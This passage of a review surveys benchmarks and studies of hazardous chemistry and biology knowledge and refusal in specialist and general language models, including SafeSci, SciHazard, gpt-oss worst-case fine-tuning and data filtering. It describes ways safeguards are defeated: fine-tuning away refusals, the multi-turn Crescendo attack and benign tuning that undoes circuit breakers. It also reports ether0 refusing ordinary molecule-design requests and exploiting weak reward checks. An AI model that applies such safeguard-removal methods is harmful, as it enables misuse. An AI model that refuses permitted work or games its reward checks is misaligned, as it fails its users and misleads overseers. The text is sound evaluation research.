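The way Jiang and colleagues selected requests may also affect the rates. They tried several versions of each request on three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, excluded requests that never produced a harmful answer, and favoured those that more of the three had answered. This probably raises the rates of related models, including the specialists built on small Llama models, and makes the gap between them and Claude and GPT-5 look wider. It cannot explain the order of the specialists, though, because ChemDFM-8B, which is built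 on a Llama model, had the lowest rate, and BioMistral, whose family was not used in the selection, had the highest.

### Knowledge and refusal in SafeSci

SafeSci, the March 2026 benchmark from Zhu and colleagues, scores safety knowledge and refusal separately, so it can show whether the two change together. Two of the 24 models it tests, Intern-S1 and the much smaller Intern-S1-mini, are specialists. Both come from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also led the work on SafeSci.

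| Model | Safety knowledge correct | Harmful requests refused | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S1 | 76% | 31% | 8% |
| Intern-S1-mini | 60% | 20% | 16% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 31% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 57% | 41% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 62% | 16% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 34% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67% | 59% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 61% | 24% |

Intern-S1 came second on safety knowledge with 76% in the paper's detailed results, although the paper's text puts it first with 82%. It scored closer to frontier models than the specialist models of 2024 had. Intern-S1 is one of the larger open models, so its score does not support the fear about small ones.

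Intern-S1-mini is a better test of that fear. It was built on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which makes Qwen3-8B close to a matched comparison, although the developers may have started from the plain version and not the chat version in the table. The specialist's overall knowledge score is one point higher. Measured against Gemini 3 Pro, that closes about 5% of the gap:

(0.60 − 0.59) / (0.80 − 0.59) ≈ 0.05

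In chemistry alone, its score rose from 52% to 63%, closing about a third of the gap to Gemini's 84%. In biology, its score fell from 56% to 44%.

Intern-S1-mini, the smaller specialist model, was less likely than Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests but more likely to refuse harmless questions. In biology, it refused 25% of harmful requests and 26% of harmless questions, while Qwen3-8B refused 41% and 7%. Intern-S1-mini seems to have largely lost the ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless questions, which a simple refusal rate would not show.

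Refusals also distort some of the knowledge scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42% on biology knowledge, far below Llama 3.1 8B's 75%, but it also refused 93% of harmless biology questions. Its low score is therefore not evidence that it knows less biology than a small open model. Intern-S1's lead over Gemini 3 Pro in biology (71% to 57%) probably overstates the difference in their knowledge, because Gemini refused 45% of the harmless biology questions.

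Zhu and colleagues also showed that scientific tuning can strengthen refusals. They fine-tuned three small general models on a mix of science questions and harmful requests that the models should decline. Qwen3-8B's refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 31% to 64%, and its overall knowledge score rose from 59% to 70%. The test questions were of the same kinds as the training questions, so the gains may not carry over fully to other requests. The models also became too cautious in biology, where their knowledge scores fell. Still, the experiment suggests that learning science does not have to weaken a model's safeguards, and that developers can limit the loss by including refusals in the tuning data.

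### Answers that break policy but would not work

SciHazard, published in July 2026, rates refusal and content separately, because a judge that checks an answer against a policy does not check whether the answer would work. Its 2,400 hazardous questions cover 12 disciplines, including chemistry, biology, law and economics. For each question, an AI system searches for evidence and writes a checklist of ten things a workable answer would need. It then rates how executable the answer is from 1 to 4, and an answer that lacks an essential item cannot get a high rating.

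To test whether harm scores reflect errors in an answer, the SciHazard team altered critical values, such as temperatures and concentrations, in 200 harmful answers so that the procedures would fail. Scores from the team's own method fell by 27% on average, while those from an AI judge asked directly for a harm score hardly changed. The experiment used Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than SoSBench's GPT-5 judge, but it shows that an AI judge can mistake a confident but useless answer for a dangerous one.

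Human experts had difficulty with the same distinction. Three doctoral researchers rated a sample of 173 questions and answers. They agreed only moderately when they gave a single harm score (0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement), but much more closely when they rated executability on its own (0.81).

The next table compares the three science-specific systems in SciHazard with some general models. The last column is the average for the answers the models gave.

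| System | Hazardous questions refused | Executability (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Intern-S1-Pro (specialist) | 68.0% | 2.47 |
| S1-VL-32B (specialist) | 44.6% | 2.23 |
| InternAgent (science agent) | 8.3% | 2.25 |
| o3 | 82.2% | 3.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.6% | 1.65 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.7% | 2.63 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.8% | 1.46 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.5% | 1.76 |

Intern-S1-Pro refused more often than Claude Opus 4.6, another exception to the idea that specialist models always refuse less. InternAgent refused very little, but this may have little to do with science training. It is an agent that plans and carries out research steps, and general models also refuse less when they run as agents. For example, DeepSeek-R1's refusal rate fell from 53.7% to 12.1% inside one research agent.

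Of these systems, OpenAI's o3 refused the most questions, but its answers were the most workable when it did respond. GPT-5.4 refused less than a fifth of the questions and gave the least workable answers. Its low rating doesn't show that it has less knowledge of chemistry than S1-VL-32B, because the ratings measure only the content of the answers. A model can respond to a dangerous question with general or safe information and may leave out much of its knowledge.

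### Recognising a risk and answering anyway

The dangerous requests in these benchmarks have a clear right response, but many real chemistry questions are ambiguous. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes Scale AI's benchmark of 600 such questions, developed under a research agreement with a US government AI centre. Chemistry experts, most with advanced degrees, wrote questions on molecular design, synthesis, purification and related laboratory work.

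Scale tested more than 30 frontier models. They answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best answered about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on their own and 48% with a model's help. That is a substantial gain in answering questions, but the test did not measure laboratory work.

The models often identified a question as dual-use but answered it anyway, and identifying the risk was only weakly linked to refusing. Their ratings of risk severity also agreed poorly with the experts' ratings. Sehwag suggests that refusals alone may therefore not be enough to handle ambiguous cases. However, many of the answers may have been appropriate, because the questions also have legitimate uses.

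DualChem's published results cover frontier models, so they cannot show whether specialist models behave differently. They also show why a violation rate should be reported with a knowledge score. A frontier model that answers an ambiguous question may give more useful help than a less guarded specialist model that gets the chemistry wrong.

### How much knowledge does willingness require?

An experiment in SoSBench comes close to separating hazardous knowledge from willingness to answer. Jiang and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B before and after unlearning, which had brought its WMDP biology score close to guessing. Its violation rate on SoSBench's biology requests fell only from 93% to 87%, and its overall rate barely changed, so a model can lose most of the measured knowledge and remain almost as willing to answer.

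A model's knowledge still has some effect on its violation rate. Unlearning lowered the biology violation rate of Mixtral-8x7B, a larger general model, from 79% to 57%. Jiang and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to poorer performance in biology rather than better judgement about what to refuse.

Some specialist models show the same mismatch between willingness and ability. BioMistral gave policy-violating answers more often than any other model in the main SoSBench comparison, although its standard version had done poorly on medical cases. In tests by Herron and colleagues, FORGE-L was similarly willing to answer, but its results were unimpressive.

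Closed models can also lose their lead in refusing when a user persists. Jiang and colleagues tried the Crescendo attack, which starts with mild questions and escalates over several turns, on a 300-request version of the test. The attack raised o4-mini's violation rate from 25% to 95% and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 93%. Newer models may resist better, and companies have other safeguards, but a determined user gains less from a specialist model's readiness to answer at the first attempt than the single-request rates suggest.

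## Open models tuned on purpose to estimate the worst case, 2025 to 2026

Developers made Galactica, BioMistral, ChemDFM and the other released specialists for legitimate science, so these models' scores cannot show what someone could achieve by tuning a model for harm. In 2025 OpenAI tried to find out by tuning its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in dangerous areas of biology. The tuned model still did worse than OpenAI's o3 on most tests. In the same month, the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute reported tuning much smaller models on text related to biological threats. Models that had never seen such text before learned slowly from it. Both results are evidence against the fear that tuning can make a small model as capable as frontier models, but the open models of late 2026 are much stronger than any these teams tuned.

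### What OpenAI tested

Developers of open models usually report how often the released version refuses dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that a determined attacker would change the model first, so they took the role of attacker themselves. They assumed that the attacker had technical skill, access to specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

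OpenAI trained one version of gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero without reducing its general ability. It trained a second version both to stop refusing and to be as good as possible at biology. OpenAI did not release either version.

The effect of the biology training should be measured against the version of gpt-oss that was changed only to stop refusing. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the public version scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while the biology version passed the experts' score of roughly 20%. Part of that gain is knowledge the model already had but that refusals kept out of its answers, so measuring from zero makes the tuning seem to have closed most of the gap to any frontier model.

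Wallace and colleagues compared the tuned model mainly with a version of o3 that did not refuse requests. Under its safety policy, OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats, and it had judged o3 to be below that level. But in July 2025, a month before the study came out, OpenAI had started treating another of its systems, ChatGPT Agent, as High.

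### How the tuned model scored

The study has four main tests. The long-form questions cover sensitive information about the stages of creating a biological threat. A multiple-choice test covers tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up from colleagues or from working in a laboratory. In ProtocolQA, the model has to explain how to fix a published laboratory procedure that contains a serious error. TroubleshootingBench uses the same task with procedures that scientists with PhDs had used themselves and that are not available online.

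The table compares the biology-tuned gpt-oss with human experts, o3, and the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The human scores come partly from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Against human experts | Against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form threat questions | above the experts' score (about 20%) | worse | within noise of all three |
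| Tacit knowledge | above a strong individual expert (63%), below the experts' consensus (80%) | one point better | about level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | below the median expert (42%) | worse | slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | below a strong individual expert (36.4%) | worse | significantly better |

The tuned model answered written questions about biology well but was much worse at working out why an experiment had failed. Wallace and colleagues noticed this weakness early and aimed some of the training at it, but the model still did worse than the experts. Troubleshooting performance is probably the better guide to how much practical help a model can give. In the laboratory trial that Rodriguez and colleagues re-examined, choosing the right materials and method was among the novices' main difficulties.

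In the model card, o3 ranks first on the tacit knowledge test as well, which contradicts the one-point lead in the study. The study tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, while the card reports results for the final one, which may explain the difference. A one-point gap is probably noise anyway.

SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks, also had mixed results. On four of its automated tests, the tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. OpenAI also reports that in a broader SecureBio assessment, which included long design tasks and manual probing, the tuned model remained below o3 in reliability and depth. The two findings are compatible, because a model can match o3 on short questions and still do worse on extended work.

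OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the tuned model did not reach High. The company also decided that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what people could already do with open models, because at least one existing model came close to the tuned version on most of the tests. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which helped support that conclusion, came out during the evaluation.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tune the other open models in that comparison or give them the same tools, so the scores understate what an attacker could get out of DeepSeek, Kimi or Qwen. The lead gpt-oss holds might shrink or disappear in a fair comparison, which strengthens the case for releasing it but makes the results less reassuring about open models as a group.

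### How much of the gain was knowledge?

According to Wallace and colleagues, most of the improvement in biology came from ending refusals and letting the model browse the web, so new biological knowledge can explain only a minority of it. Using more computing power on each question, by taking the most common answer from several copies of the model, did not raise the scores.

OpenAI's experiment mostly tested how well a model could be made to use what it already knew or could look up, rather than whether tuning puts dangerous knowledge into a model, which is the fear about specialist models. Wallace and colleagues say that many harmful capabilities depend on broad knowledge rather than reasoning, and that further training on the missing material could have added more.

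OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data to remove hazardous content, especially on biosecurity, and had cut several biology datasets by about half. An unfiltered model of the same size might therefore have reached a higher level after tuning. To check, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. Once both models had stopped refusing, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. They infer that the cut had little effect, and that an attacker might not gain much quickly by adding biology text.

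The comparison supports that inference only for ordinary biology. OpenAI reused the filter for hazardous documents from GPT-4o, an older model, so o4-mini's data may have passed through it too. If so, both models lacked the dangerous material, and comparing them cannot show what difference it would have made.

### How far the result applies

gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as most specialist models. It uses only 5.1 billion of them at a time and fits on a single data-centre graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory, so a small group could run it. OpenAI also released a smaller version, gpt-oss-20b, which can run with 16 gigabytes. Wallace and colleagues concentrated on the larger model because it is more capable.

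Although gpt-oss-120b is a large model, its results are still useful evidence on whether tuning can make a small model match the frontier. One of the world's best-equipped AI companies tuned it, and it still fell short of o3 on most tests, so a model a tenth of the size would probably have fallen further short. The results are much weaker evidence of how dangerous a large open model could become.

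The age of the 2025 result is a more serious limitation. In December 2026 SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) assessed an OpenAI model several generations newer than o3 and found it highly capable in biology, though not a distinct step up from its immediate predecessors. The tuned gpt-oss already trailed o3 in 2025 and would be further behind the frontier now, but an attacker in 2026 would start from a better open model. By Raschka's index of general ability, the best open models are now about three months behind the best closed ones, and the 2025 result does not show what tuning would do to them. Wallace and colleagues warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High. They also cautioned against judging each release only by how much it adds, because a series of small gains could take open models past the threshold without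 any one release standing out.

OpenAI had an interest in the outcome because it wanted to release the model. It gave three outside reviewers (SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang) an early draft and unpublished details of the training. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked most urgent. One result was a new troubleshooting test that could not have leaked into anyone's training data. Outsiders still cannot repeat the work because OpenAI has, understandably, not released the tuned model.

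The evidence is most limited for chemistry. OpenAI's verdict covers "Biological and Chemical" risk, but all five tests in that part of the model card are about biology. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that tuning open models improved their results on hazardous chemistry tasks. The biology results therefore give little reassurance about chemistry.

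### Tuning small models on biothreat-related text

*Deep Ignorance*, the study that audited WMDP's biology questions, comes closer to testing whether tuning can add hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues investigated whether developers could protect an open model by removing dual-use biology from its pretraining data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on the full data, and for the others they removed documents containing terms associated with biological threats. The strictest filtering removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in the final phase.

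The filtered models scored at about the level of guessing on the cloze version of the WMDP biology test, in which the model does not see the answer options. They did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general ability. The filter used less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The team then tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of biothreat-related scientific text. The filtered models were far harder to change than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Researchers have typically undone that kind of safeguard within a few hundred training steps, but O'Brien and colleagues say their filtered models resisted for up to 10,000.

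Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, interpret the same experiment less favourably. They treat 10,000 steps as the most needed to recover the lost performance, and estimate that a run of that length would cost about $50 in rented computing, assuming the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to train a model. On either interpretation, filtering slows an attacker much more than later safeguards do, but the two interpretations differ on whether the protection was still holding at the end.

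O'Brien and colleagues concede that 305 million tokens is not a large amount, and that anyone able to run the first hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think getting good text would be harder. Even WMDP, a fairly harmless stand-in, was expensive to make. Collecting dangerous material could require more expertise, although nobody has measured how much the quality of the text matters.

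The slow learning is somewhat surprising. If medical tuning added little because general models had already been trained on the medical papers, then a model that had never seen biothreat-related text should gain a lot from it. The models may have learned slowly because there was so little tuning text, equivalent to about 0.06% of what each had been trained on in pretraining. ChemDFM's developers used over a hundred times as much text, 34 billion tokens of chemistry. The experiment shows that tuning on a modest amount of new text does not quickly make up for its absence from pretraining. It does not show what the larger amounts used for real specialist models would do.

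### Did the unfiltered model improve?

The unfiltered model is more relevant to the fear about specialists, because most open models have been trained on at least some biology of this kind. The question is whether tuning such a model on further text would raise its score. O'Brien and colleagues used the unfiltered model as a baseline to measure how far the filtered ones could recover. They plot its scores during tuning, but they discuss the filtered models and draw no conclusion about whether the unfiltered one improved. Their experiment therefore can't be cited as evidence for or against the claim that tuning makes an ordinary small model more knowledgeable about biological threats.

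The starting scores do show how much it would have had to gain. The table compares its scores on the robust and cloze versions of the WMDP biology test, corrected for guessing, with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a free general model of similar size.

| Model | Robust set | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered 6.9B model, before tuning | 24% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 53% | 28% |

Tuning would have had to roughly double the unfiltered model's corrected scores to match those of a model that anyone could already download. Meta had trained its Llama 3 models on about 27 times as much text, most of it presumably unrelated to pathogens. For someone who wanted a small model with more of this knowledge, choosing a better general model would have been easier.

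O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until they reached about 50% on the full WMDP biology test, and did not teach them to follow instructions. A more capable small model might learn more from the same text because it could connect the text to more related knowledge. The team also notes that other ways of tampering could work better than theirs, so the resistance it measured is not guaranteed to hold against them.

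### Looking things up, and willingness to help

A model does not need to remember a fact if it can look it up. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and gave them to the models with and without the abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well with the abstract because filtering had removed the knowledge but not their ability to read and use it.

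This fits OpenAI's finding that a web browser contributed much of the gain in biology. It also limits what a WMDP score can show about any open model in 2026, since the test measures a model's recall and people now commonly run models with search tools. O'Brien and colleagues reasonably add that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the tool without the model. The model would then be useful mainly for explaining and combining the search results, which none of these multiple-choice tests measure.

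The team also tested circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after pretraining to disrupt a model's processing of dangerous subjects. It stopped models from using the abstracts, which filtering could not do. But benign tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly made it ineffective, while the filtered models gained no dangerous knowledge. Tuning a model on cardiology papers might likewise remove such a safeguard by accident and raise the model's WMDP score, even though the papers taught it nothing about pathogens. When a specialist model outscores its base model, evaluators cannot conclude that it has learned something hazardous until they rule this out.

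Filtering pretraining data seems to do little to reduce a model's willingness to go along with harmful requests. Other researchers have removed toxic and other harmful text, and some of the resulting models were easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on scientific facts because they are precise and come from a small number of documents. Going along with a harmful request takes no special knowledge, so they think a model can pick up the tendency almost anywhere.

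### Protein models

In October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published a related result on protein language models, which are trained on the amino acid sequences of proteins. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins but stayed about as good with other proteins, and the effect was stronger in larger models. Further training restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. The paper, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), describes filtering as effective and selective but "not necessarily durable".

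These results do not apply directly to chemistry- and biology-tuned language models. A protein model can fill in a missing part of a sequence or estimate a mutation's effect, but it cannot read a question, explain a procedure or plan an experiment. It therefore cannot take a test like WMDP and is of little use to someone without training. Attackers would also face different obstacles, because most relevant protein sequences are in public databases, whereas good text on dangerous procedures may be hard to obtain. Maiwald and colleagues measured how well the models handled viral proteins, but there is not yet an accepted way to convert such scores into an estimate of danger.

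## Newer science models and the improved generalists, 2025 to 2026

The specialist models that Oak Ridge tested on WMDP in 2025 were mostly built on old or weak base models, so their scores may understate what scientific tuning can do now. The best newer specialists have outperformed frontier generalists at particular scientific tasks. In 2025, ether0, which has 24 billion parameters, did so at designing molecules, and the much larger Intern-S1 at planning chemical syntheses.

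General models also improved on WMDP without being tuned for chemistry or biology. By May 2026, Meta was reporting that a model it had built for programming scored 78.1% on the biology questions, 15 points above Galactica. High scores have become so common that evaluators now rely on harder tests of practical laboratory problems, on which small models still score far below frontier models.

### ether0

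FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, trained ether0 on 640,730 chemistry problems, each with a molecule or a reaction as its answer. The tasks include finding a molecule with a given formula, turning a chemical name into a structure, predicting a reaction's product and making a molecule more soluble. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* compares ether0 with general models such as Claude and OpenAI's o1, with the specialists ChemDFM and TxGemma, and with four chemists who could use drawing software but not look anything up. ether0 had the highest accuracy in every category that required a written answer.

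Tuning clearly helped here, since DeepSeek-R1, a far larger general model, solved fewer than 1% of the problems in many of the categories. In *ether0*, FutureHouse's announcement of the model, Narayanan, Braza and colleagues (2025) describe one task on which ether0 scored 0% for the first 100 training steps and then began to find correct answers. They argue that general models already contain a lot of chemistry but are bad at applying it to molecules, and that a modest amount of reinforcement learning can fix this. If so, ether0 gained skill in using chemistry more than it gained new facts.

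On multiple-choice questions about the properties of molecules, ether0 lost its lead, scoring 50.1% to o1's 52.2%. With one example in the prompt, it beat all the frontier models tested. But this version of o1 dated from December 2024 and was no longer the strongest model available. Narayanan and colleagues name o3 and Claude Opus 4 as the best models on tests of chemical knowledge.

The ether0 paper contains no test of hazardous knowledge comparable to WMDP. The closest material is a set of multiple-choice problems about official hazard labels and lethal doses, which make up about 1% of the training problems. FutureHouse trained ether0 to refuse to design internationally controlled compounds. In its announcement, FutureHouse says the paper reports red-teaming (deliberate attempts to get harmful output from the model), but the June 2025 version has no section on it.

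Outside researchers later found that these safeguards sometimes block harmless requests. ether0 refused at least once on 983 of 1,000 prompts in *MolRGen* (2026), a benchmark for designing new molecules. It refused about 11% of all attempts to generate a molecule and about 40% of attempts to predict a property, often on the grounds that the substance could be harmful. Most of the refusals the researchers inspected were unwarranted, because the prompts were ordinary requests to optimise a molecule. The results don't show how ether0 responds to dangerous requests.

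### Intern-S1, TxGemma, MedGemma and their successors

Shanghai AI Lab's *Intern-S1* (2025) describes a science model with 241 billion parameters, 28 billion of them active at a time, built from the general model Qwen3-235B. Its developers continued the base model's pretraining on 5 trillion tokens. More than 2.5 trillion of these were scientific, over 70 times as much scientific text as ChemDFM's developers used. They also gave the model a separate way of splitting written molecules and proteins into tokens, so that the letter C in a chemical formula is represented differently from the C in a DNA sequence or a list of exam options.

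Shanghai AI Lab reports that Intern-S1 outperformed the best closed models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, at planning how to synthesise molecules, choosing reaction conditions and predicting whether crystals are stable. The lab also argues that open general models had been improving quickly at mathematics and general reasoning but hardly at all on specialised science tasks. Tuning had more room to help on those tasks than on medical exams, which general models already handled well.

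SafeSci and SoSBench report the hazard results for Intern-S1. That model is too large to support the fear about small models, and the smaller Intern-S1-mini showed barely more safety knowledge than Qwen3-8B, the model it was built from.

Google has two families of specialist models. TxGemma, for drug development, is based on Gemma 2 and has 2, 9 or 27 billion parameters. MedGemma, for medicine, is based on Gemma 3 and has 4 or 27 billion. TxGemma scored below ether0 on all the written-answer tasks in FutureHouse's tests. MedGemma's gains over Gemma 3 were on medical exams, which are poor evidence of weapons-related knowledge.

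Developers have since built both very large and compact science models. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) presents a trillion-parameter successor to Intern-S1. *Logos* (2026) describes a compact model for molecular design that learns first from a larger model's written reasoning and then from reinforcement learning that rewards chemically valid structures. The model resembles ether0 in its training and narrow purpose.

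### What a win at molecule design shows

A model can excel at designing molecules but know little of what WMDP tests. Questions about pathogens require biological facts, which ether0's training hardly covered. Narayanan and colleagues also say that ether0 has "little to no utility" for practical matters such as setting up a reaction, struggles to recall the common names of compounds, and does poorly on the standard chemistry test ChemBench.

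Reinforcement learning also rewards only what a program can check. A program can count the atoms in a proposed molecule, but a correct count doesn't mean that anyone could make it. FutureHouse found that its model exploited weak checks by proposing implausible structures, so it had to compare each proposal's rings and chemical groups with those of known molecules. This comparison still doesn't involve making the molecule in a lab.

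A model that can change a molecule to improve a useful property might be retrained to optimise for a harmful one, and a general test of hazardous knowledge would not detect this. Training ether0 took only about 50,000 examples per task. On predicting reactions, it reached 70% after 46,000 examples, while a dedicated chemistry program scored 64.1% after nearly 480,000. But the final stage of ether0's training alone used 384 data-centre graphics cards for four days.

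Narrow models can also be used with more general ones. FutureHouse made ether0 available as a tool for Phoenix, its chemistry agent, so that a more general system can plan the work and query ether0 about molecules. Testing ether0 by itself would then understate what the combination can do, though the combination would still depend on the general model for most of the knowledge that WMDP and the laboratory tests measure.

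### General models on WMDP

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reported WMDP scores for 18 general models. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, dated May 2026, adds scores for four open-weight models. The table shows a selection, with Meta's four results at the bottom. Models capable of extended reasoning used it before answering.

| Model | Biology | Chemistry |
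|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 60.5% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.6% | 61.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 79.4% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.2% | 79.4% |
| o4-mini | 87.7% | 71.8% |
| Code World Model (32B) | 78.1% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder (480B) | 83.2% | 65.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 73.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 76.5% |

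The o4-mini scores are within half a point of Oak Ridge's, which suggests that differences in method matter little when a model answers in the expected form.

All 18 models beat the human experts in both subjects, and Shanghai AI Lab takes this as a sign that hazardous knowledge could be readily accessible through current models. The human baseline is weak. It comes from an earlier study by Dev and colleagues, which tested two experts in each subject and gave them up to a week but no outside resources. The chemists scored 43.3%, which means they knew about a quarter of the answers after correction for guessing. Few people know all of the many specialised topics that WMDP covers.

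Zephyr-7B had already passed the expert baseline in both subjects by early 2024. SciGLM-6B scored 61.4% and 43.4% in its better runs at Oak Ridge, almost exactly the experts' level. These scores don't show that SciGLM is as useful as two weapons specialists, so a score above the baseline doesn't measure danger.

The smaller models in the table are more informative, because two of them are closely related to the base models of the newer specialists. Qwen3-8B is the base model of Intern-S1-mini, and Mistral Small 3.1 is the next release after the model that FutureHouse tuned to make ether0. Both scored about 16 points higher than Galactica in biology, without any scientific tuning. If Intern-S1-mini or ether0 scored around 79%, most of that knowledge would have been there before tuning.

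Tuning also has less room to make a measurable difference. Qwen3-8B is only 9.1 points behind o4-mini in biology. A specialist that scored 2 points higher than Qwen3-8B would close 22% of that gap, but 2 points is within the margin of error even if the evaluator compares the models question by question.

Small general models have also improved on questions about toxicity. In 2024, tuning Llama-3-8B on molecules did not narrow its large gap to GPT-4o on SciKnowEval's questions about toxic proteins. When Shanghai AI Lab used questions from the same benchmark in 2025, Qwen3-8B scored 84.7% and a later version of GPT-4o scored 82.2%. Qwen3-8B scored 47.1% with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. The difference is so large that it may partly reflect how the model presented its answers, but an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model still reached 84.7% without tuning on toxicology.

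### Hazardous knowledge in a programming model

Meta built Code World Model to write and reason about computer code. It has 32 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as Galactica's largest version. It still scored higher than Galactica on WMDP, by about 15 points in biology and 20 in chemistry, and its chemistry score was almost the same as GPT-4's 64.7% in 2024.

Some of this lead may come from better test-taking. Code World Model reasons before it answers, and Meta used another language model to extract its choice when the answer was badly formatted. Galactica probably had no such help at Oak Ridge. Shortcuts in the biology questions may have helped too. But even if Code World Model got all 405 shortcut questions right, its score on the robust set would be

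(0.781 × 1,273 − 405) / 868 ≈ 0.679

At 67.9%, it would still be slightly ahead of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the best small general model in the audit of those shortcuts. Its score may partly reflect shortcuts that the audit missed, but it probably also reflects a good deal of knowledge of the biology.

A company training a programming model has no reason to tune it on pathogens or toxic chemicals. Its knowledge of them most likely comes from the broad mix of pretraining text, which can include textbooks, encyclopedias and research papers. The filtering experiment by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues supports this, because filtering the pretraining data removed most of the measured knowledge. Scores seem to depend more on whether a model has seen the relevant documents than on whether its developers call it a science model.

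Specialising in programming may still have lowered chemistry scores. Qwen3-Coder has 15 times as many parameters as Code World Model but scored about the same on the chemistry questions, and both scored clearly below gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick. However, the models differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

General developers now also collect scientific text on a scale that early specialists could not match. Reflection AI trained Beam, its open-weight generalist of November 2026, on 23.8 trillion tokens, over 200 times the size of Galactica's scientific collection. The developers took special care to preserve scientific and technical documents and to extract text from PDFs, the usual format for research papers. They describe Beam as competitive with larger open models such as GLM-5.2 and say that it needs three to four times less computing power to run than many models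 of its class. This comparison covers general ability, and the report assesses biological and chemical weapons separately.

### Why WMDP no longer separates the best models

The best biology scores are too close together to rank the models reliably. Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, scored 85.1% in the Shanghai tests, and o4-mini, from 2025, scored 87.7%. Most of the strong models scored between them, and the margin of error on the difference between two such scores is about 2.7 points. The top chemistry scores are further from the maximum, but the chemistry set has fewer questions, so each score is less certain.

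Scores also depend on more than knowledge. Qwen3-8B gained 7 points in chemistry when it reasoned before answering, although its parameters stored the same facts. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 64.7% in chemistry without extended reasoning, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 72.3%. The newer model was stronger on most general tests, so it is unlikely to have understood less chemistry overall. It may have refused some questions, or its developers may have changed the training data. Newer models are also more likely to have seen the questions in training.

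### Harder tests

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures how well a model gives practical help with laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. SecureBio also has a Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, on working with dangerous pathogens, and a Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, on troubleshooting in molecular biology. BioLP-Bench tests whether a model can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure that would make the experiment fail.

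The questions that Meta used from the three SecureBio tests can have several correct options, and the model has to identify all of them. With five options, random guessing would succeed on about one question in 32. Meta also commissioned its own questions about the practical side of working with biological agents, using harmless stand-ins for the dangerous ones. Code World Model scored 69.5% on those with a single correct option and 28.7% on those with several. The two sets contain different questions, but a drop that large suggests that ordinary multiple choice overstates what a model knows.

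The table shows Meta's results on the harder tests. The human scores for WMDP and BioLP-Bench are those that Shanghai AI Lab uses.

| Model | WMDP biology | Molecular biology | Human pathogens | VCT, text only | BioLP-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 60.5% | 33.0% | 31.0% | 22.0% | 38.4% |
| Code World Model | 78.1% | 32.7% | 31.2% | 23.8% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 38.5% | 33.2% | 25.7% | 12.5% |
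| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 41.8% | 39.4% | 27.3% | 15.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 47.4% | 48.1% | 40.7% | 25.0% |

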